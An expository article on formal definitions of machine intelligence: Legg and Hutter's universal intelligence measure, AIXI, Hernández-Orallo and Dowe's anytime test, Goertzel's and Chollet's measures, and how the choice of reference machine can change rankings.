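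### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check their formula by asking whether it ranks a series of agents in the expected order. They don't calculate any scores. Below the top of the series, they rely on informal arguments about which agent should do better in most environments.

They start with an agent that chooses its actions at random. It gets some reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern, so they expect its score to be low. An agent that tried to fail could score lower. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions that with suitably symmetric weights the random agent would score exactly 1/2, so any agent with a lower score would be worse than chance.

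IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks below a simple learner, like the specialist in the example, but they don't compare it with the random agent. Legg's thesis adds that an agent that can learn to predict only endless zeros or endless ones would outscore Deep Blue, because environments with such sequences have very short programs. Legg admits that the measure becomes somewhat counterintuitive when used to compare very specialised agents.

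The simple learner keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter argue that the learner earns more reward than the random agent in almost all environments, since almost all contain some pattern that the table can capture, and they conclude that it has a higher score.

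The next environment contains a pattern that the table can't record. The agent can go up or down, and in cycle k it earns 2^−k if its latest action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate. The observation never changes, so the table has only one entry for up and one for down, with nothing about the previous action. As long as one action has the better record, the agent takes it 95% of the time, including the times it picks that action at random. It then repeats itself in about 90% of cycles and earns nothing in those, whereas a random agent repeats itself only half the time.

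The table learner may therefore do worse than chance here. This matters for the informal argument because such a simple environment has a large weight. Doing better in almost all environments doesn't guarantee a higher score if the exceptions are simple enough.

Legg and Hutter's next agent remembers two steps. Its table uses the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn that alternating between up and down brings reward. They argue that it should score higher than the first learner because it can adapt to every pattern the first learner can, and to others. This is again true only in general, because a bigger table takes longer to fill. In an environment that always rewards the same action, the agent with the smaller table might discover this sooner and collect more reward.

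Even an agent that remembers two steps will do badly if it maximizes only its next reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^−(k+4) or climb for no reward. An agent at the top slides down whatever action it takes and earns 2^−k. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding down earns 1/4. Over infinitely many cycles, always resting earns a total of 1/16, while always climbing earns 1/3.

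Both table learners usually rest because resting has the better immediate reward, but their random actions occasionally take them up the slide. The next agent plans ahead by choosing, for 90% of its actions, whatever gives the highest estimated total over the next two rewards, so it usually climbs. Legg and Hutter again conclude that this agent generally does better than the previous one and so scores higher.

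The series could continue with more memory and foresight, but Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. If each does better in some environments, the answer depends on the exact weights and rewards. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is also sceptical that anyone will prove interesting general facts about the measure. A proof would either depend on the particular choices in Legg and Hutter's definition, which the paper considers unlikely, or work regardless of those choices and so show very little.

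AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability in proportion to its weight, so simpler environments are more likely. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that made the result more likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises exactly this score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes AIXI's opposite, a twin that minimises expected reward and gets the lowest possible score.

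AIXI's top score is weak evidence that the formula measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter developed the formula from an earlier ranking that Hutter had designed around AIXI. Hutter provided better evidence by proving that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. The proof shows that the highest-scoring agent would be extremely capable, but not that the formula ranks ordinary agents correctly.

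Nobody could build AIXI, because it is incomputable, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. A computable agent can use a table that lists AIXI's action after every possible history up to a certain length. If the table is long enough, almost all the reward that AIXI expects comes before the table runs out. The paper also finds that there are generally gaps between the lowest and highest achievable scores where no agent falls.

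A table like this resembles the one in the philosopher Ned Block's objection to the Turing test. Block described a machine that passes by looking up its replies in an enormous table, apparently without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure, but reply that they don't care how an agent works, or how inefficient it is, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

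### Nobody can calculate the score

The most obvious practical objection is that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce a result and which will run for ever. If someone finds a 40-bit program for an environment, the environment's weight is at least 2^−40, but it is higher if a shorter program exists. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) listed this as a weakness. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

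Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal first and then look for ways to improve the tests.

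The comparison defends the definition well but helps less with ranking agents. A single regularity proves that a sequence isn't random, but agent A can beat agent B in one environment without having the higher score. In their discussion section, Legg and Hutter propose testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Later researchers tried this approach.

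### Humans might get a strange score

Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that people would score badly. They expect a person to spot the patterns in extremely simple environments, but they don't know how people would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, so a person who can cross a crowded room without thinking might be helpless if the same scene arrived as a long string of symbols. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some machine-learning programs might score higher than people.

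Legg and Hutter don't reply to this worry in their discussion section, and they say earlier in the paper that the answer is difficult to know without experiments. In their survey of intelligence tests, they propose that a tester who wants scores to reflect knowledge of the world could measure the complexity of each environment relative to some background material, such as Wikipedia. The program for an environment would then only have to supply what the background material doesn't. For example, an environment that requires English would need a long program to describe the language from scratch, but a much shorter one if the program could draw on Wikipedia. The shorter program would give the environment more weight, which would raise the scores of agents that know English.

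This might well bring the human score closer to what people expect. But Legg and Hutter present their measure as free from bias towards any species or culture, and a tester who uses Wikipedia gives up some of that neutrality. A low human score on the original measure could be correct, because human intelligence may be more specialised than people tend to think.

### Reward may be a poor substitute for goals

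In the formula, every environment provides rewards that total at most 1. This is easy to arrange in a game such as chess, but the universe has no built-in rewards, let alone bounded ones. People's goals also seem to come from within. For example, touching something hot is bad because it causes pain, which arises in the person rather than in the environment.

Legg and Hutter agree that reward is an interpretation of what has happened in the environment, and consider making it part of the agent. But an agent with full control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. The limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system, so nobody would have to assume that the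 universe obeys it. For simplicity, they leave the goal system inside the environment.

Their reply explains where rewards could come from, but a capable agent might still not care about them. An agent that skilfully pursued some other goal could score no better than one that acted at random. Legg and Hutter accept something close to this when they introduce rewards, writing that intelligence an agent doesn't apply to any goal would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That doesn't quite cover an agent with a different goal, because an observer might easily notice its skill.

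Rewards also make a low score harder to interpret. Legg and Hutter point out that when experimenters train animals with food, it is hard to separate solving a task from working out what the task is. A rat that fails to press a lever may be unable to learn the right sequence, or may not have discovered that the lever matters. An agent that has to infer its goal from numerical rewards may score low for either reason.

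## Counting time, resources and prior experience

One agent can be faster than another by needing fewer turns to reach its goal, less time by the clock, fewer computing operations, or fewer examples to learn from. A program that plays a million practice games overnight takes far less time than a person who plays a thousand games over ten years, but it needs a thousand times as many games. Which of them learned faster depends on whether one counts time or games. Universal intelligence counts only turns, which Legg and Hutter call cycles, and even then the ranking of two agents can depend on how many turns they play.

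### A quick start or a better finish

Legg and Hutter imagine two agents, a settler and an explorer, that can each earn up to 1 per cycle. The settler quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it. The explorer spends 80 cycles trying different actions, earning only 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle.

| Cycles played | Settler's total | Explorer's total |
|---|---|---|
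| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

After 80 cycles the explorer is 56 behind the settler. It then gains 0.1 per cycle, so it catches up after another 560 cycles, at cycle 640. A tester who stops before then will rank the settler first, and one who stops later will rank the explorer first.

Researchers often handle this problem by *discounting*, which means giving less weight to later rewards. In geometric discounting, they multiply a reward that is i cycles away by γ^i, where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 when it is 100 cycles away. After dividing by the sum of the weights, the two agents score:

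Settler: 0.9

Explorer: 0.2 + 0.8 × γ^80

The term γ^80 is the share of the total weight that falls after the 80 cycles of exploring. The explorer scores only 0.21 when γ is 0.95, but 0.94 when γ is 0.999. It outscores the settler when γ is above about 0.9983.

Legg and Hutter didn't want a ranking to depend on a number someone has to pick, such as a discount rate. The rate γ sets how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, roughly 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 20 cycles at 0.95 and about 600 at 0.9983. For any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also considered weighting the reward in cycle i by 1/i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, much as people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. But when scoring starts at the first cycle, this puts more than 99% of the weight on the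 first 80 cycles, and the explorer loses, 0.21 to 0.9.

They instead relied on capping an environment's total reward at 1, which lets the environment determine how much late rewards are worth. Suppose one version of the game halves the rewards every cycle and another reduces them by only 0.1% per cycle. Both scale the rewards so that a perfect player would earn 1 in total. The settler earns 0.9 in both versions, while the explorer earns about 0.2 in the fast-shrinking version and 0.94 in the slow one. Universal intelligence includes both versions and weights each by its simplicity, so nobody has to pick a discount rate. But the choice of reference machine affects how much patience is worth, because it determines which reward schedules have short programs.

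Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue that this arrangement favours agents that act well quickly. An environment generally needs a longer program to hold back much of a limited total reward than to give it out early, so most of the reward will tend to come in the first few interactions. If they are right, agents that settle early on a way of acting will tend to score higher on universal intelligence.

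### Free thinking time

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent that spends a thousand years on each action gets the same score as one that chooses the same actions in a second. AIXI can therefore consider every possible future before it acts without lowering its score. Legg and Hutter propose counting running time in a practical test, but only for the programs that describe environments, not for the agent's own thinking.

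Legg and Hutter defend leaving the agent's resources out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that a resource limit would be "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, since every agent would face them anyway. It would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter still want efficient algorithms but treat efficiency as a separate quality. One form of efficiency does raise an agent's score on their measure, because an agent that learns from fewer cycles has more cycles left to collect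 reward.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size. The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker, because a limit on an agent's speed affects its score only if the test has a deadline, and this formula has none. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also point out that ignoring computation makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, since a program that blindly searched every possibility might qualify as intelligent.

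### A test with a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an *anytime test*, which a tester can stop at any moment to get an estimate of an agent's intelligence. The estimate should improve as the test runs longer. The test has to suit both agents that act within microseconds and agents that need hours.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe average the rewards an agent earns in a fixed time over the number of actions it takes. If they added up the rewards instead, a very fast agent that did only slightly better than chance could win by taking an enormous number of actions. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and use *balanced* environments, in which an agent acting at random can expect to average 0. They also exclude environments in which an agent can reach a point where nothing it does affects its reward.

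Averaging creates another loophole, because an agent could act at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop. Suppose that in a ten-second test it earns −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first five seconds and then does nothing. Its average is 0.2, although it has shown no skill. To close the loophole, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only some of the actions, starting from the first:

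actions counted = actions taken × (time of last action ÷ length of test), rounded down

Here that is 5 × 5/10 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. Both of those actions earned −1, so the agent's score is −1. An agent that keeps acting until the end loses little or nothing.

The full test begins with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, it adjusts both:

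new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward ÷ 2)

new time limit = old time limit × 1.5

An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to complexity 10, while one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. The time limit grows whatever the agent does. After 34 rounds it is about a second, and after another dozen it is about two minutes, so a slow agent eventually has time to act. The test never uses the same environment twice, so agents can't memorise answers. An agent's final score is its average reward over all the environments it has faced.

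Complexity also has a new definition, since Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable:

complexity = program length + log(longest response time)

The formula uses whichever program for the environment gives the lowest total. It includes the environment's response time over a limited number of interactions, so an environment that replies slowly counts as more complex.

The anytime test still requires a choice about how much speed should matter. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed is crucial if the test is short and matters less if it is long. A brilliant agent that needs a minute for each action would score about 0 on a one-second test.

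A long test has a different problem. An agent at the limit of its ability moves up when it succeeds and down when it fails, so its gains and losses there should roughly cancel, and its average will fall as the test continues. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect complex environments to contain simple patterns that a capable agent can still exploit, which would keep its average up. But they have not confirmed that scores settle above zero.

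### Dividing by computation

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed counting computation directly. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines two measures. *Pragmatic general intelligence* is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, with weights for how likely each goal and each environment is. *Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* adjusts this for the computing resources the agent used. In outline:

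pragmatic = sum of (weight of environment and goal × success)

efficient = sum of (weight of environment and goal × success ÷ computation used)

Goertzel chose these weights to describe people and practical AI systems, which have some general ability but specialise in particular goals and environments. A household robot could get most of its score from tasks found in homes, however simple or complex those tasks' programs were. Someone has to choose the weights, or estimate them by observing where the robot works.

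The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one program has a success rate of 0.9 on a task and uses 1,000 units of computation, while another has a success rate of 0.6 and uses 100. The first has the higher pragmatic score, but the second scores higher when success is divided by computation, at 0.006 to 0.0009. As with Yudkowsky's optimization power, dividing by resources can favour the weaker agent, but defining both measures at least allows ability to be compared separately from efficiency.

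An agent's score can also depend on whether a test measures computation or clock time. A program moved to a computer ten times as fast finishes sooner but performs the same number of operations. It may score higher on an anytime test with a tight deadline, but its score will not rise on a measure that divides by the number of operations.

### The same mind at a higher speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. An exact copy of a person's mind that ran 10,000 times as fast would be a speed superintelligence. In a four-hour afternoon,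 it could do as much thinking as the person could in 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years.

Whether the copy is more intelligent than the person depends on the measure. Universal intelligence gives them the same score, because they would choose the same actions and the environment would wait for both. Goertzel's efficient measure also scores them equally if the resource it counts is operations. The anytime test ranks the copy higher whenever the person runs short of time.

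One way to separate speed from quality is to give the slower mind more time. If the person can solve a problem in 20 years that the copy solves in an afternoon, the difference was speed. If the person could never solve it, speed alone wouldn't have helped the copy either. Psychologists similarly distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential, and they usually put intelligence tests in the second group. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that many difficult problems seem beyond weaker solvers even with unlimited time, but they doubt that speed and intelligence are independent. A system that quickly offers a reasonable answer and then improves it seems more adaptable than one that offers nothing useful for a long time.

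Many real environments have deadlines. A driver who takes a minute to decide to brake drives badly, even if the decision is right. So if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in environments, running a mind faster makes it more intelligent, though the extra speed doesn't give it any idea it couldn't have reached before with enough time. Bostrom thinks the difference might matter less in the long run, because any form of superintelligence could eventually create the others.

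### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Agents also differ in how much they had to know or practise before they became good at something. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that tests of skill alone can't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or more training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, since nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the intelligence.

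Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to what it knew at the start and what it experienced while learning. He separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces. For example, a training algorithm that can learn many video games is the system, and the finished network that plays one of them is a skill program. After training, the tester freezes the skill program and measures how well it handles new situations in the same task. Chollet attributes this skill to the program and credits the system with producing it.

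The formula for a system's intelligence is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD ÷ (P + E)]

In this formula, θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training that brings the system to that level, and p is the probability of each one. A system that reaches the level only half the time therefore gets credit for only half. The other three terms use the same idea as Kolmogorov complexity. They are all fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which is 1,000 bits in this example:

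| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P, priors | How much of the solution the system's starting state already supplies | With the starting state as an aid, 800 bits would complete the solution, so P is 0.2 |
| E, experience | The relevant information offered at each step that is new to the system, added up over training | Ten examples offer 30 such bits each, so E is 0.3 |
| GD, generalization difficulty | How much is missing even with the starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training | Another 500 bits are needed, so GD is 0.5 |

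Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits might be that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails when −0.1 also turns out to be true. A program that stored both points and gave each new number the label of its nearest neighbour would have been right, although it takes longer to write down. If the shortest rule from training had been good enough, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the learner's measured intelligence.

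Under Legg and Hutter's measure, agents do well on average by expecting simple patterns, whereas Chollet's gives no credit on tasks where the simplest rule that fits the past also works in the future. Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't penalize an agent for using Block's enormous table of answers, but in Chollet's formula a system that starts with the complete solution has priors of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0, so it scores zero.

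Chollet's definitions also give a way to measure *transfer*, the use of what a system learned in one task to do better in another. If the solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long, but only 200 more bits are needed given the solution to an old game, the difficulty of generalizing from the old game to the new one is 0.2. If 900 more bits are needed, the difficulty is 0.9, and success depends much less on what the system already had. For simplicity, Chollet's main formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors, though he says one could extend it to systems that learn throughout their lives.

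None of these terms measures time. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates Chollet's measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. "Speed" is misleading, because a system that took a year to learn from ten examples would score the same as one that took a second. Chollet says the formula could also include efficiency in time, computation, energy and risk, but he leaves these out because he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful target for AI research.

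### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose one learner reaches the required skill after 10 examples and another reaches the same skill after 10,000. A test of skill can't distinguish them. It is tempting to conclude that the first is a thousand times as efficient, but Chollet's formula counts relevant new information instead of examples. Here are four ways the story could go, with ω × θ set to 1 and both learners certain to succeed:

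| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, absorbs them quickly | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 examples, absorbs them slowly | 0.2 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 examples, nearly all irrelevant | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 examples, starts with most of the solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The slow learner's experience is greater than 1 because the formula counts information again each time the learner sees it without absorbing it. If each example contains an average of 3 relevant bits that the learner hasn't yet absorbed, the total is 30,000 bits, or 30 times the length of the solution. The fast learner scores about 60 times as high. But if nearly all of the 10,000 examples were noise, the slow learner did not fail to absorb relevant information, and the two scores are equal.

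The last learner also needed only ten examples, but it scored low because its starting state supplied 90% of the solution, leaving at most 10% to work out. Someone who counted only the examples would have overrated it. Comparing learners by the number of examples is therefore fair only if they began with similar knowledge and the examples were equally informative. Chollet adds that the learners should be able to learn the same tasks and that the tester should compare them at the same skill level.

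Better teaching also raises a system's measured intelligence without changing the system, because well-chosen examples let it reach the required skill with less experience. Since ω reflects what the evaluator cares about, someone interested in human-like intelligence can give no weight to tasks that people never face. Chollet accepts this and doesn't claim to have found the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

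### What does a language model already know?

A more practical objection is that nobody can measure priors and experience well for a model trained on a vast amount of text. No one can calculate the exact values for any system, because they depend on shortest programs that no general method can find. Estimating them is especially hard for such a model because it requires working out how much of each task's solution was already in the text, perhaps in a different form.

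It is also unclear when learning starts. Suppose someone shows a trained language model ten examples of a new puzzle. If the trained model is the system being measured, whatever it learned from text is part of its priors. These may be large, which leaves little generalization difficulty and a low score, as with the last learner in the table. If the system is the untrained network together with its training method, its priors may be small and the text counts as experience. There can then be much more generalization difficulty, which raises the score, but also much more experience, which lowers it. The same model could have very different scores, and its answers to the puzzle don't show which one to use.

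Chollet concedes that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, so he proposes controlling it through the design of the test. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and the tester should limit the training data and list the knowledge that the tasks assume. He recommends assuming only what people seem to have from birth, such as a basic grasp of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the fact that some things act on purpose. He followed these rules in designing ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. His formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge, so a model trained on a lot of poetry loses almost nothing on a grid puzzle.

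This reply deals with memorised answers better than with unequal knowledge. A model can find a secret puzzle new even if it has read thousands of descriptions of similar ones. Chollet says that testers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Taken strictly, this would rule out most large language models. Their scores would still show that they can solve unfamiliar puzzles, but not how efficiently they acquired that ability.

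Identical copies of a trained model have the same prior knowledge, so researchers can use them to compare two training methods without measuring it. If they teach each copy the same new task by a different method, with equally informative examples, the method that needs fewer examples to reach the required skill is more efficient for that task. Two models trained by different companies on different text don't have a common starting point, so they can't be ranked this way by the number of examples they need.

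## Formal reasons why rankings can conflict

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. We can use dominance to rank two agents without choosing weights. In the first section, agent A dominated agent B, but they faced only two tasks. Over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other.

### Every agent has an environment that suits it

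An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and described this as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of how little the condition guarantees. Google's self-driving car drives better than AIXI would because it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, but it does worse in environments unrelated to driving, so neither agent dominates the other.

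In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal. Their proof starts by supposing that some agent B dominates agent A. The two must act differently at some point, because otherwise they would receive the same rewards everywhere. Leike and Hutter then construct a "buddy environment" that brings both agents to that point. From then on, it gives the maximum reward if the agent does what A would do there, and no reward otherwise. A therefore receives more reward than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that B dominates A.

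Even an agent that never moves has buddy environments, such as a minefield where the first step is fatal. If two agents ever act differently, each has buddy environments where it does better than the other, so dominance can't rank them. These environments are computable because a program only has to store one action and the events before the disagreement. They also need only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller sets of environments too.

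Despite the theorem, one agent can still dominate another on a fixed list of tests. A list of fifty puzzles, for example, may well include none that favours the weaker agent.

### The same rewards on another machine

If dominance ranks nobody, a ranking over all computable environments needs weights, and Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine. In the third section, a simple learner outscored a specialist on one machine. A second machine might have a built-in command for the specialist's best environment but need a long program for the learner's best one:

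| Environment | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward | Bits on the first machine | Bits on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The learner scores about 0.091 on the first machine and the specialist about 0.017. On the second, the specialist scores about 0.128 and the learner about 0.016, although both agents behave exactly as before.

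Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They point out that the change can alter each environment's weight by at most a constant factor, which limits how much the scores can move. The factor depends on the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. If a 7-bit translator exists in each direction, no environment's complexity changes by more than 7 bits, so no weight changes by a factor of more than 128. But one agent's score could still shrink by a factor of 128 while the other's grew by the same factor. The learner would be guaranteed to stay ahead only if its score were more than 16,384 times the specialist's, and it is only about five times as high. With longer translators, the learner would need an even larger lead.

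*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that the choice of machine can put almost all the weight on any one environment. Such a machine computes the chosen environment from the one-bit program "1" and runs any other environment's program only if a long string of zeros precedes it. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and 20 zeros are enough to keep the combined weight of all the others below one in a million. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue ranks near the top.

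Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage because it lets one formula measure many kinds of intelligence. They mention chess intelligence, which one could measure with a machine on which chess environments have short programs. That works for scoring chess, but it doesn't help anyone choose a machine for measuring general intelligence.

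### Weights that make everyone equal

A bad choice of weights can also remove all differences between agents. Hibbard considers environments that have a limited number of states and never return to a state they have left, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 for it and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted, and it can't use the knowledge afterwards because the state never recurs. Every agent therefore scores exactly 0.5.

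Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition, since the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state. People still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past.

Leike and Hutter get a similar tie by a different method, when only an agent's first m turns count. Suppose each agent has two possible actions. On their machine, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each turn, and the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one on each turn whose bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so the resulting actions are equally likely to be any sequence, and every agent gets the same score. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, partly because its shortest program is longer than m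 bits. The tie disappears if more turns count but the machine stays the same.

### How AIXI can become one of the worst agents

AIXI's top score depends on its using the same reference machine as the measure. With a different one, it can score extremely badly. Leike and Hutter prove that for any rule of behaviour a program can follow, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that rule almost regardless of what happens.

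Leike and Hutter make AIXI obey a rule by giving a large weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent obeys but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks the rule. Suppose AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in this environment. As long as it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never finds evidence against this belief. Breaking the rule has only about a 1% chance of earning any reward, and that reward is at most 1, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects obedience to earn more than about 0.01. Leike and Hutter call these starting beliefs a *dogmatic prior*.

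In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third digit right. AIXI follows the rule and averages 1/3, whereas an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. The threat that keeps AIXI following the rule fails if AIXI maximizes only its next reward.

An AIXI with the wrong dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. An unmodified AIXI can also score badly if the measure is chosen to penalize it. Suppose 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward otherwise. AIXI then scores at most about 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which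 it scores almost as high as any agent can.

The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where changing it adds only a limited number of mistakes. This is because a predictor sees what happened whether or not it guessed correctly, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent avoids an action because it wrongly expects a bad result, it may never discover the error.

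None of this changes the result of a test in which two programs attempt fifty tasks with weights that the testers fixed beforehand. The rewards are facts about how the programs behaved, and the program with the higher weighted total won. But the testers can't claim that the weights follow from mathematics.

### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a more sensible machine might give a more sensible ranking. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for example by allowing it only a few internal states and symbols. They also report that choosing between natural machines made little difference to how their simple agents ranked. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports much the same after minor changes to one very simple machine, but that result doesn't show how a quite different machine would behave.

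Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from a trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the trusted machine. Judging by their figures, the limit on length would probably also have to be very strict. With a threshold of 0.001 for expected reward, the dogmatic machine needs only a 10-bit translator to run the trusted machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the length of the rule AIXI has to obey, which can be very short, such as "always do nothing".

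Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a trusted machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, he imagines universal computers running random programs, some of which make one computer imitate another. If each computer came to be imitated a stable share of the time, those shares could serve as weights for the computers. Müller proved that the shares never stabilize, and he argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will leave a similar ambiguity.

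*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a code for describing simpler machines. It may be easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine, but according to the treatise, this doesn't solve the problem.

Alexander and Hutter propose a symmetry condition. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, where a negative reward is a punishment, and pair every environment with a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They require both environments to have the same complexity. On a machine that meets this condition, an agent that ignores rewards scores 0, and an agent altered to mistake punishments for rewards and vice versa gets minus its original score.

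This excludes some biased machines, but not enough. Alexander and Hutter show that anyone can make a machine symmetric by adding a bit to the start of each program that determines whether the machine swaps rewards and punishments. If someone did this to Hibbard's machine, the chosen environment and its mirror image would each have a weight of about 1/4. Two environments, instead of one, would then determine almost the whole score.

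Hibbard makes a more practical proposal, which is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language and set a minimum and a maximum length for their programs. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from determining the score. The maximum leaves a finite number of environments, so the weights don't have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows. The language would include arithmetic, which he expects to make the environments more like the physical world. People would still have to agree on the language and the limits, but these choices would be explicit.

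### Can one environment be enough?

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician, avoids weights in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He first shows that no single *deterministic* environment can measure intelligence. In a deterministic environment, the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards. A second agent can therefore earn the same reward as any first agent by repeating a recorded list of its actions, ignoring everything it observes. If this environment were the test, every agent would count as only as intelligent as some agent that ignores its observations.

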